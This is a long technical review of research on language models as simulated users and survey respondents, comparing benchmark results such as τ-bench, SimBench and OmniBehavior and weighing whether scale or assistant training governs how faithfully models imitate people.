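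When a conversation went wrong, simulators were more likely than people to try something else and less likely to complain. GPT-4o changed its request or strategy in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The participant answered "No" and then repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different route.

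Such a customer is easy to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but lower with the specialised models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the specialised models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism, which seems right given those models' low scores on the rest of the index.

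These success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check of the final database, and the participants often disagreed with it. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success, since an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request can pass the check and still disappoint the customer. The 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulator is therefore a difference in benchmark scores that doesn't translate directly into a difference in customer satisfaction.

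Stronger models did not rate the agent more reliably when simulating users. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined closely, gave higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again, and slightly lower ratings for whether it had finished the task. Across the general-purpose models, agreement with people's ratings ranged from 68.8 to 78.3, compared with 97.4 between groups of people. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest and weakest models tested, scored highest of these models.

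### How far to trust the comparison

The obvious weakness is that the participants were paid role-players, who have a reason to type as little as possible and finish. This may explain some of the terseness that the simulators lack.

The screening could have biased the comparison in the other direction. GPT-5 checked whether participants followed their instructions, played the character naturally and avoided making up facts. It agreed with a researcher's separate labels on 43 of 51 conversations, and it more often rejected good conversations than accepted bad ones. Careless, confused and uncooperative people were presumably more likely to fail this check. If so, the human benchmark underrepresents them, and the simulators may be even less like real customers than the index suggests.

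Counting words is crude too, but at least one of the main findings doesn't depend on it. The researchers ran a separate classifier, trained to recognise formal writing, on messages from people and from a simulator using the ordinary prompt. It labelled 70% of the simulator's messages as formal and 52% of the people's. Nobody has similarly checked the error-reaction score by having annotators mark how customers respond to actual mistakes.

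These problems give little reason to expect that stronger models are better simulators than their results suggest. They apply to every simulator in the test, and it would be an odd coincidence if they penalised Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular. The narrow scope of the result seems more worrying. τ-bench covers two kinds of customer service, with one style of prompt, and a model that simulates an airline customer poorly might still simulate a programmer well.

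### Real requests for code and writing

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with WildChat users, who had gone to a chatbot because they wanted help with code or writing. The comparison therefore doesn't rely on paid actors. The scores below are Jensen–Shannon divergences, so lower is better.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B parameters | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
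| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.472 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.454 | 0.582 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 0.433 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 0.478 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | 0.387 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The Llama result is the best-known support for this view, since a model with 8 billion parameters simulated users more faithfully than one with 70 billion. It is weaker evidence than it seems because the models come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, so they differ in training as well as size, and they practically tied on writing.

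The Qwen3.5 results count against this view. Coding divergence fell by a third from the smallest model to the largest, from 0.579 to 0.387. Mehri and colleagues call the trend among the smaller Qwen models inconsistent. The 35B model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and scores very close to the ordinary 4B model, so it looks out of place by total size but roughly where one would expect by computation per token. The remaining exceptions are the 2B model, which did worse than the 0.8B model, and the 122B model, which uses about 10 billion parameters per token and beat the 27B model.

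Other families also improved with size. On coding, Google's open Gemma 4 models improved from 0.435 for the smallest to 0.297 for the largest, and OpenAI's open models from 0.409 at 20B to 0.343 at 120B. The full GPT-5.4 was well ahead of its mini and nano versions, although nano narrowly beat mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both of Google's cheaper closed models. A developer choosing within one family would do well to pick the largest model.

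These data support the claims that capability is an unreliable guide to faithfulness and that it so far hasn't been enough to match real users, but not the stronger claim that it has no effect. It took about 150 times as many parameters to cut the Qwen family's coding divergence by a third. Another cut of a third would bring it to about 0.26, roughly where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already are, and still far above the 0.028 for other real users.

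The target of 0.028 is somewhat unfair, however. The real users talked to ChatGPT models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People adapt to the assistant they're using, so real people talking to Qwen3.5 would probably also differ from the WildChat users by more than 0.028. The simulators also worked from short summaries of what each person wanted, which leave out most of what that person knew and had already tried. Both problems inflate the gap for all the simulators, and neither is evidence that a bigger model would fail to close the rest.

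Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors closely resemble those Zhou and colleagues saw in customer service. In coding conversations, it was good at simulating problem-solving, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and spotting mistakes. But it failed to reproduce users who were terse, businesslike and commanding, and instead produced users who were enthusiastic, grateful and fond of greetings. GPT-5.4 shows the same split, with a coding divergence of 0.163 for how users make requests and 0.417 for their communication style. It still did better on style than GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 0.520, but remained far from matching real users.

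Strong models from different companies also resemble each other. When Mehri and colleagues compared every simulator with every other, 30% of the pairs had a divergence below 0.10, much lower than any simulator's divergence from real users. Combining several popular models is therefore not enough to produce a realistic population, although some mixtures help a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the divergence from real users to 0.226.

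Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks near the bottom in one of the two studies and at the top in the other. Different measures and tasks could explain this, but the prompts may matter too. Mehri and colleagues told their simulators that users make typos, are lazy about typing and spread information over several turns, and a stronger model may be better at acting on such hints. Whatever the reason, the disagreement makes it hard to produce a single ranking of models as simulated users, because a model's place depends on the kind of user it has to simulate.

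### Predicting one person's next action

Both of those studies compare groups, but a simulator could match a group's habits and still fail to predict what a particular person would do in a particular situation. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the prediction of individual behavior with its OmniBehavior benchmark, which contains three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform.

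The model receives a short profile of a user, part of that user's history and a description of the current situation, such as a video, an advertisement or a customer-service chat. It then predicts what the user did. The answer is a yes or no (such as whether they liked the video or bought the product), a viewing time, or the words they typed to customer service. There are 6,000 such tasks, and the maximum score is 100.

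Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44.55, the highest of 11 models. The open model GLM-4.7 was second with 41.46, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 40.49 and GPT-5.2 with 39.07. Most of the others scored in the thirties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the written answers, which might have favoured other Claude models, but Opus 4.5 would still have come first on only the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 did not judge.

Chen and colleagues treat the best model's score of 44.55 as evidence of a large gap. Comparing it with human performance is more useful than comparing it with a perfect 100, because nobody can reliably say whether a stranger will like a video. Three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, about 12 points above the best model. The annotators were at a disadvantage because they had to search through histories of up to 32,000 tokens.

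More capable models seem to do better on this test, at least within a family. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.48, Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.49 and Opus 4.5 scored 44.55. GPT-5.2 beat the much older GPT-4o by nearly 3 points. The pattern is less consistent across families, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.60, below GPT-4o. Giving the models more history, up to 128,000 tokens, didn't consistently improve their predictions. They did use some of the history, because replacing a user's history with someone else's made the predictions clearly worse.

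The predictions showed a familiar positive bias. Real users liked, bought or otherwise responded positively less than 10% of the time, but Chen and colleagues report that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40 to 60%. In customer-service chats, real users were often openly angry, while simulated users mostly stayed neutral or pleasant.

The simulated users were also harder to tell apart than real people. The researchers recorded how often each user took each of 19 actions, then divided the variation within one user's history by the variation between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real people and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones, so a single simulated user's behavior varied nearly as much as behavior did across users. A model with a higher prediction score can still have this problem, which may matter more than prediction accuracy to a developer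 who wants a varied set of test users.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the models above are old by the standards of late 2026, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones. There is less evidence on those, and it is more mixed.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) gives the view some support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how human simulated chat messages and Reddit posts seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B did not score much higher than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. Because the ratings come from a language model, they are weak evidence about realism.

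The strongest evidence against this view comes from Zhou and colleagues' *OdysSim*, which shares several authors with the τ-bench study. It averages scores from 23 tests of simulating people. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored about 65, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 48.3. A gap that large would normally be enough to conclude that more capable models simulate people better.

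But much of that gap comes from tests that have little to do with imitating a user. Four of the 23 test whether a model can work out what people in a story know, believe or intend. On those four, the three strong models averaged 31 to 37 points more than Qwen3-8B. On the four tests of conversation, which include writing a user's messages to an assistant, they averaged only 3 to 6 points more. On one of these, which simulates people getting help with a document, Qwen3-8B narrowly beat all three.

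That result only partly holds up. *MIMESIS*, from October 2026, reports scores on the same index for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They again scored well above the small Qwen models overall, at 62.5 to 64.9. But Qwen3-8B did much better on the story tests than before and worse on conversation, so the strong models led by 13 to 17 points on the story tests and by 11 to 13 on conversation. On one story test, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 23 to 81.3. A change that large probably reflects how the researchers ran the model, for instance whether they let it reason before answering. Stronger models do seem to have an advantage in simulated conversation, but its size is uncertain.

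*MIMESIS* also tests whole conversations by comparing simulated users with human reference conversations. Claude Opus 5 scored highest among the general-purpose models, at 80.6 out of 100. Strong models now have little trouble staying in character, and GPT-5.5 scored 99.3 for matching the user's persona. Claude Opus 5 scored much lower on how it revealed information over the conversation (69.5) and on pacing (72.5). The talkative air-purifier customer had the same weaknesses, even though Claude Opus 5 is several generations newer than GPT-4o.

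On τ-bench itself, the researchers report that an agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, between 82.4% and 84.4% with the three strong simulators, and about 48% with two small Qwen3.5 models. The strong simulators were therefore too easy to serve, by 19 to 21 points, and the small ones too hard, by 15 or 16, so the stronger models were no closer to real customers in this comparison.

The human success rate in this comparison may have been measured with an older agent. The paper lists GPT-5.5 as the agent, but 63.6% is the same rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with people and GPT-5.2. If the human conversations are theirs, some of the extra success with strong simulators may come from a better agent, and the small simulators may have made the task harder than the figures suggest. Checking this would require testing GPT-5.5 with people. None of these studies includes the strongest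 models released in the last months of 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest simulators still make the agent's task too easy.

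## The view that fidelity grows with scale

The case for scale starts from the fact that base models learn by predicting text, much of which consists of people stating opinions, explaining choices and complaining about refunds. A model that has learned how retired farmers and graduate students tend to differ on taxes will predict a forum post about taxes better than one that has learned only grammar. So although nobody set out to build a simulator, a base model has to learn a great deal about who says what to keep reducing its errors.

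The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. This weakens the objection that developers don't reward realistic user behaviour, although they may not reward it in later stages. Developers also know how to improve that prediction, because a base model's errors fall predictably as they add parameters, text and computation. If the argument holds, the gap between simulated and real people should shrink without anyone working on it directly.

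Models do learn something of this kind. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. GPT-4 answered as participants would under each version of an experiment, and the difference in its answers between versions was taken as its prediction. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, which matched or beat human forecasters. Memorization can't easily explain this, since many of the experiments were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4's success alone doesn't show that larger models do better.

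### Changing only the compute

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested that directly. They used 85 base models with the same architecture and the same source of training text, so the models differed only in size and amount of training. The smallest had 0.2 billion parameters and the largest 12 billion. Each model faced three kinds of task:

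- The World Values Survey covers people's views on subjects such as family and religion in many countries. Given a description such as a religious, working-class woman in rural Bangladesh, the model had to predict how people like her answered.
- Psych-101 is a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. In one, a participant has tried three of four buttons, earning 80, 81 and 61 points, and the model predicts which button comes next.
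- Americans' Changing Lives is a survey that has followed the same people since 1986. The model saw a person's earlier answers, for instance about how often they phone friends, and predicted their answer in 2019.

The measure of error was *loss*, which is low when a model gives high probability to what people did. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.) For the values survey, loss was the KL divergence between the real and predicted distributions of answers.

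Loss fell steadily with compute on all three tasks. Compute explained 97% of the variation in loss on the psychology experiments, 88% on the long-running survey and 85% on the values survey. These figures come from a line fitted to the best model at each compute budget, which leaves out some of the scatter among all 85 models, but the trend is still strong. Nobody had trained these models to simulate people, so the skill must have come from predicting web text.

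### Larger models and a looser fit

Models this small are too weak to be useful simulators, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 base models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They combined each model's general benchmark scores into a single number and checked how well that number predicted the model's loss.

General capability explained 60% of the differences in how well models predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. It also explained 60% of the differences on the long-running survey. On the psychology experiments, it explained between 2% and 72%, and less than 30% in 13 of the 22.

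This contrast explains much of why researchers disagree about scale. If a developer adds compute and changes nothing else, the model gets better at predicting people. But the models a developer chooses between also differ in their training text, and a model can gain on benchmarks by training on more mathematics and code, which would do little to improve its predictions about people in Pakistan. In Myanmar, for example, compute explained 90% of the variation in error among the 85 controlled models, but general capability explained almost none of it among the 35 larger ones. The finding that stronger models aren't reliably better at simulating customers on τ-bench is therefore compatible with a real effect of scale.

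Tests of everyday common sense were the benchmarks most closely related to how well models simulated Canadians' answers, and programming was among the least related. This fits the idea that a model can become much more capable in ways that don't help it imitate people.

Differences in training text also seem to explain the differences between countries. In a sample of a billion tokens of web text, Ziems and colleagues counted 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of large cities in Myanmar. The more often a country's cities appeared, the more closely a model's general capability tracked its success at predicting that country's people (rank correlation 0.8). City mentions are a crude measure of how much of the training text covers a country's opinions, but the explanation is plausible, because getting better at predicting text won't reveal what people in a country think if hardly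 anyone has written it down.

### Behaviour that scale may not fix

Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve performance on at least a third of the psychology experiments. In one, the rewards from different buttons are related, so learning about one button helps people guess the rewards from others. Loss on this experiment didn't fall with compute at all. Another involves choices between gambles, where people differ in how much risk they accept and may not be consistent between sessions. A third tests whether people carry over what they learned from a related task when the right strategy may have changed.

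One possible explanation is that small models hadn't understood the experiments from the prompt. To check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments and compared sizes again. The largest model still had no statistically significant advantage over the smallest on four of the five weakest tasks, though it did on two tasks that had scaled well before. This makes a problem with the prompt less likely, but the test can't rule out improvement in models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

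The exceptions are also weaker evidence against this view than they first appear. In seven of the eight experiments behind the "at least a third" estimate, the problem is that loss is only weakly related to accuracy, the share of choices that a model predicts correctly. In four of those seven, compute explained at least 80% of the variation in loss, so the models' probabilities improved even though their top guesses didn't reliably become more accurate. This improvement may not help predict one person's next choice, but a simulator that samples from those probabilities could still produce a more realistic mix of choices.

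The eighth, with the related buttons, is the only one with no compute trend. Even there, among the larger models, the more capable ones had lower loss, and general capability explained 36% of the variation. The models in the controlled test may have been too small to show a trend.

Predicting how people's lives change looks harder. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, correctly predicted 65% of answers in the 2019 survey. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would require over 1,000 times more compute, and that accuracy would never exceed 77% if the trend continued.

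### Checking a forecast

Their most optimistic forecast concerns Myanmar. The lowest average error among the larger models was 0.48, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that as little as 83 times the compute would bring it close to zero. This doesn't follow from the law they state, which is

log L = β log C + α

Here L is loss, C is compute, and β is −0.25 for Myanmar. Under this law, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56. Using 83 times the compute multiplies it by about 0.33, which takes 0.48 down to 0.16. That would be a big improvement, but it is not close to zero. Getting to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute. (Even a perfect model would have an error of around 0.05 on a four-option question with 30 respondents, the smallest group included, because of chance differences between the sample and the population.)

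The researchers got 83 by calculating 10^(0.48/0.25), which treats the slope as a fixed drop of 0.25 for every tenfold increase in compute. They describe the trend as "log-linear", which could mean that. But a fixed drop would soon take the error below zero, and KL divergence can't be negative, so the trend has to flatten at some point, probably before the error reaches zero.

Another problem with all these forecasts is that they start far above the range of compute used to fit the trend. Ziems and colleagues measured the effect of compute in models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 operations. Yi 1.5 34B was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The forecast for the long-running survey therefore starts at roughly 7,000 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit, and extends to 1,000 times more than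 that. The researchers cite a case in which someone predicted a model's loss to within 0.2% at 300 times the fitted range, but that is a much shorter extrapolation. They sensibly advise readers to treat the forecasts as rough magnitudes.

### Models that people actually use

Most simulators run on instruction-tuned models, which Ziems and colleagues left out. Hu and colleagues used SimBench to test 45 models, both base and instruction-tuned, on 20 datasets that cover opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and joke ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80 out of 100, where 0 matches a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Its predictions were off by an average total variation distance of 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the equal-shares guess. Ten models scored below zero.

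The scores generally rose with size:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B parameters | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | – | 28.40 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | −0.65 | −1.91 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 7.66 | 18.62 |
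| Gemma 3, 27B | 5.53 | 18.33 |

Hu and colleagues call this trend log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds a similar number of points. The instruction-tuned Llama models fit this well, gaining about five points per doubling. If gains continued at the rate between the two largest Llama models, the family would need a model with about 2.5 trillion parameters to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The base Qwen models gained much less, 4.6 points between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

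In each of the three families, one base model did worse than a smaller one, although for Qwen the difference was tiny. The Llama result may be an artefact of compression, because the researchers compressed the 70-billion-parameter base models to four bits per parameter and the smaller ones to eight. In their test on an instruction-tuned Llama, four-bit compression raised the distance from human answers by 0.010, which is more than the 0.004 difference between the two base Llama models.

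Letting models reason for longer before answering didn't consistently help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it had a reasoning budget, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when it was told to think step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini gained about a point with more reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning poorly matches the quick, intuitive way people often answer. The view that fidelity grows with scale is about more training, not longer reasoning, and four models are too few to show that reasoning never helps.

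SimBench scores also rose with general capability. Across eight models, their correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, 0.71 with Chatbot Arena ratings, and only 0.48 with scores on a mathematics competition. Hu and colleagues conclude that broad knowledge matters most for simulation. This is plausible and fits the weak role of programming in the values survey, but eight models are too few to establish it. The 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about 0.01 to 0.94 for Chatbot Arena, so Arena ratings could predict SimBench scores nearly as well as MMLU-Pro does, or hardly at all.

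Some serious failures are not visible in the averages. The leading models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that gives every answer an equal share. All five leading models that Hu and colleagues examined were also less accurate at predicting a particular group's answers than a whole population's. Accuracy fell by about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice and about 1 point for groups defined by gender. These drops are probably larger than they would be on a typical survey, because the researchers chose questions on which groups disagree.

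### The price of instruction tuning

The table shows that instruction tuning helped larger models and hurt several small ones. The effect of tuning also depended on how much people agreed in their answers. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by the *normalized entropy* of people's answers, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if answers are evenly split.

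Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Tuning lowered scores where people were most divided. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, and many interesting survey questions are more evenly divided than that.

The researchers then used a regression to separate two effects of tuning. It made the models' predicted answers less varied, which lowered scores by an average of 1.74 points. Its other effects, probably including a better grasp of the instructions, added 6.46 points. The net gain was 4.72 points, so on this evidence instruction tuning improves simulation overall, even though the loss of variety hurts it.

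Some of the base models' advantage on divisive questions could come from vague predictions rather than information about how opinion divides. A model that always guessed equal shares, whatever the question, would also do best where people are evenly split.

The second, more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues used stated percentages only for the instruction-tuned models, so the +4.72 measured for tuning includes the effect of switching from answer probabilities. When they used probabilities for the tuned models too, scores fell sharply, in many cases far below zero. Using a different method for each kind of model gives both a fair chance to perform well, but a developer who samples answers from a tuned model, as simulating a customer requires, may not get the measured benefit.

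### The strongest models of 2026

SimBench's best model dates from early 2025, which leaves open whether the trend continued. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, answer this for surveys with sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model estimated what share of a population would choose each answer. The researchers then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate:

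r = V / G

V is the average variance of a single person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. A model with half the squared error is therefore worth twice as many respondents. Some of the results were:

| Source of the estimate | 961 older questions | 250 new poll questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
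| GPT-6 Sol | 15.6 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7 | 32.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |

This is the best evidence that stronger models predict people better, because the ranking closely matches which versions their developers present as weaker and stronger. Successive releases improved too. On the older questions, OpenAI's Sol models scored 14.2 in version 5.6, 15.6 in version 6 and 20.3 in version 6.1. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, though, so the improvement could come from better data or methods as well as scale.

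Memorised results probably help the models on some of the older questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey, and between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes. The new polls are a good check because pollsters ran them after the models' training had finished. The models ranked in almost the same order on them, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

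The numbers are still modest. If a population is split 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and a poll of 49 by about 7. The simpler method of using another population's real answer to the same older question was worth 9.8 respondents, more than any of the five open models tested.

Progress was also uneven, as Ziems and colleagues' results would suggest. On a set of American survey questions, a simulator's worth rose from 8 respondents with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 79 with Claude Fable 5.2. On Afrobarometer, which covers African countries, it rose only from 5 to 17. When Claude Fable 5.2's estimate of the share of people giving an answer was off by more than 5 percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues think the models lack the same information because they draw on largely the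 same public record. If so, a bigger model trained on that record may be unable to correct those errors.

### Exceptions and the step to conversation

Some recent studies find no such progress. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-4.1 came last with 50.36, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 60.96 and the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 63.63. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested whether simulated people's answers to different questionnaires are related in the same way as real people's. Of three successive Llama releases, the newest did worst on two of three measures. These tests are narrower than SimBench, and the models are older than the best of late 2026, but the results are a reason to check a simulator when upgrading it.

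GPT-4's success with experiments doesn't rule out large errors, because a model can rank effects correctly while exaggerating all of them. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had frontier models answer as participants in experiments. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The models' estimates were off by 1.254 to 3.895 on average, while social scientists usually call an effect of 0.8 large. If simulated participants answer too much alike, the spread shrinks and d grows, even if the model gets the difference between the groups right. A model that Ye and colleagues trained on human data was off by only 0.224.

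The main studies behind the case for scale also use fixed answer options. A model can predict how many people will call family "very important" without predicting how they would phrase it, what they would leave out, or when they would lose patience and quit. Ziems and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such fixed choices and leave conversation to future work. When simulated coding and writing conversations were compared with WildChat, larger models did seem to simulate users better, at least within some model families, but the strongest simulators were still far from matching real users.

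Ziems and colleagues tested only base models because later training tends to make a model's answers less varied. The cleanest evidence that fidelity grows with scale therefore comes from models that developers rarely use to play a customer.

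## The view that assistant training is the obstacle

The third view is that most simulators fall short because they run on instruction-tuned models. A larger assistant may know more about how customers type, but it has also learned to write clear, polite and complete messages, and prompting it to play a customer may not undo that. People who hold this view therefore expect larger models to be better simulators if they are trained to write as users, but only slightly better if they are assistants prompted to play users.

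### How reward training changes the mix

A base model spreads its probability over everything people might write, including fragments, rants and polite letters. Assistant training favours some of these over others. Developers usually first train the model to imitate example replies. They then collect judgements about which of two replies is better, train a second model to predict those judgements as a score called the reward, and adjust the language model to increase that reward. To keep the model from drifting too far, they subtract from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence between the adjusted model and the one they started with.

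Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the result this reward training would have if it worked perfectly:

q(x) = p(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Here p(x) is the starting model's probability of writing message x, r(x) is the reward for that message, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a base model reproduces the lamp shop's real openings exactly, and training gives a reward of 1 to full, polite requests and 0 to everything else. Before rescaling, the formula multiplies the weight of full requests by e² (about 7.4) when β = 0.5 and by e⁴ (about 55) when β = 0.25. The last column uses the success rates from the original example (50% for fragments, 70% for partial requests and 90% for full ones).

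| | Fragment | Partial | Full | Agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 64% |
| β = 1 | 37% | 22% | 40% | 71% |
| β = 0.5 | 22% | 13% | 65% | 79% |
| β = 0.25 | 4% | 3% | 93% | 88% |

The rarest kind of opening becomes the most common, although training never penalized the others. Fragments still make up 4% of openings, but a test with 20 simulated customers has about a 40% chance of including no fragments. At β = 1, the mix of openings is slightly more even than the real one but still wrong, so a simulator can misrepresent its users without losing variety.

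Korbak and colleagues use this formula to defend the penalty, because without one the ideal result is a model that writes only the highest-scoring message. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, emphasise that even with the penalty, the model loses behaviour that people engage in but raters don't approve of. Both are right, since the outcome depends on the size of the rewards relative to β, and the formula doesn't give that ratio for a commercial model. The formula also covers only the reward stage. Imitating example replies can make a model's output less varied too, according to earlier work cited in *PRISM* (2026), a sampling paper unrelated to the PRISM conversations.

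### Whether the effect carries over to users

The lamp shop example differs from real assistant training, which rewards the assistant's messages rather than the user's. Raters don't usually compare two ways of asking for a refund. In principle, a model could learn to answer politely and still imitate curt customers accurately, so anyone who blames assistant training has to show that it also changes how the model writes the user's messages.

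One good reason to expect assistant training to interfere with simulating users is that a model prompted to write a user's next message normally writes it as its own reply, and it was trained to make its replies helpful and thorough.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, looked for carry-over without role-play. They had each of 11 open-weight models answer a question, then inserted the marker that opens the user's turn and let it continue. Another model judged whether the continuation was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to the conversation so far. Genuine follow-ups were rare when the models always chose the most probable next token. On school maths problems, accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, while the follow-up rate never exceeded 1%. The Qwen models usually repeated the original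 question, OpenAI's open models mostly repeated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 most often carried on planning as the assistant.

Low follow-up rates on maths problems aren't necessarily unrealistic, because people often say nothing after getting the right answer. Random sampling also raised the rates considerably. On one instruction-following test, the largest Qwen model reached 43.7% and the smallest 27.7%, although the rates for the models in between did not consistently rise with size.

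The same researchers then trained Qwen3.5-2B further on about 5,000 examples of multi-turn maths conversations. This training targeted only the assistant's replies, but genuine follow-ups rose from 1–2% to 46–48% on two benchmarks, so training one side of the conversation can change the other. The result fits poorly with the third view, because more assistant training produced a more responsive user. The training was meant to teach collaboration over several turns, so the kind of assistant training may matter more than the amount. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether the original assistant training caused the low rates.

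Shapira and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, using 120 pairs and 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, they measured the probability each model gave to each option, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They dropped a pair from a type of game if either model put too little probability on the permitted answers, or if both predicted poorly. In the remaining 235 comparisons, the base model predicted people better in 213 and the tuned model in 22. Prompt format doesn't explain this, since base models still predicted better about five times as often as tuned models when both received identical prompts. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage in correlation grew from 0.22 among models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14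 billion.

Tuned models did better on simpler decisions, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also won the first round of the bargaining games by 61 to 32, but lost the later rounds by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to tuned models predicting the behaviour people endorse, which is a decent guide until someone has been cheated and wants to retaliate. This resembles the SimBench trade-off, where tuning helped on questions that most people answer alike and hurt on divisive ones. These results suggest that a simulated customer's opening request could be fairly realistic, and its reaction to a third failed attempt much less so. But predicting a choice is a different task from writing a message, and a growing gap between base and tuned models doesn't mean that the tuned ones get worse with size.

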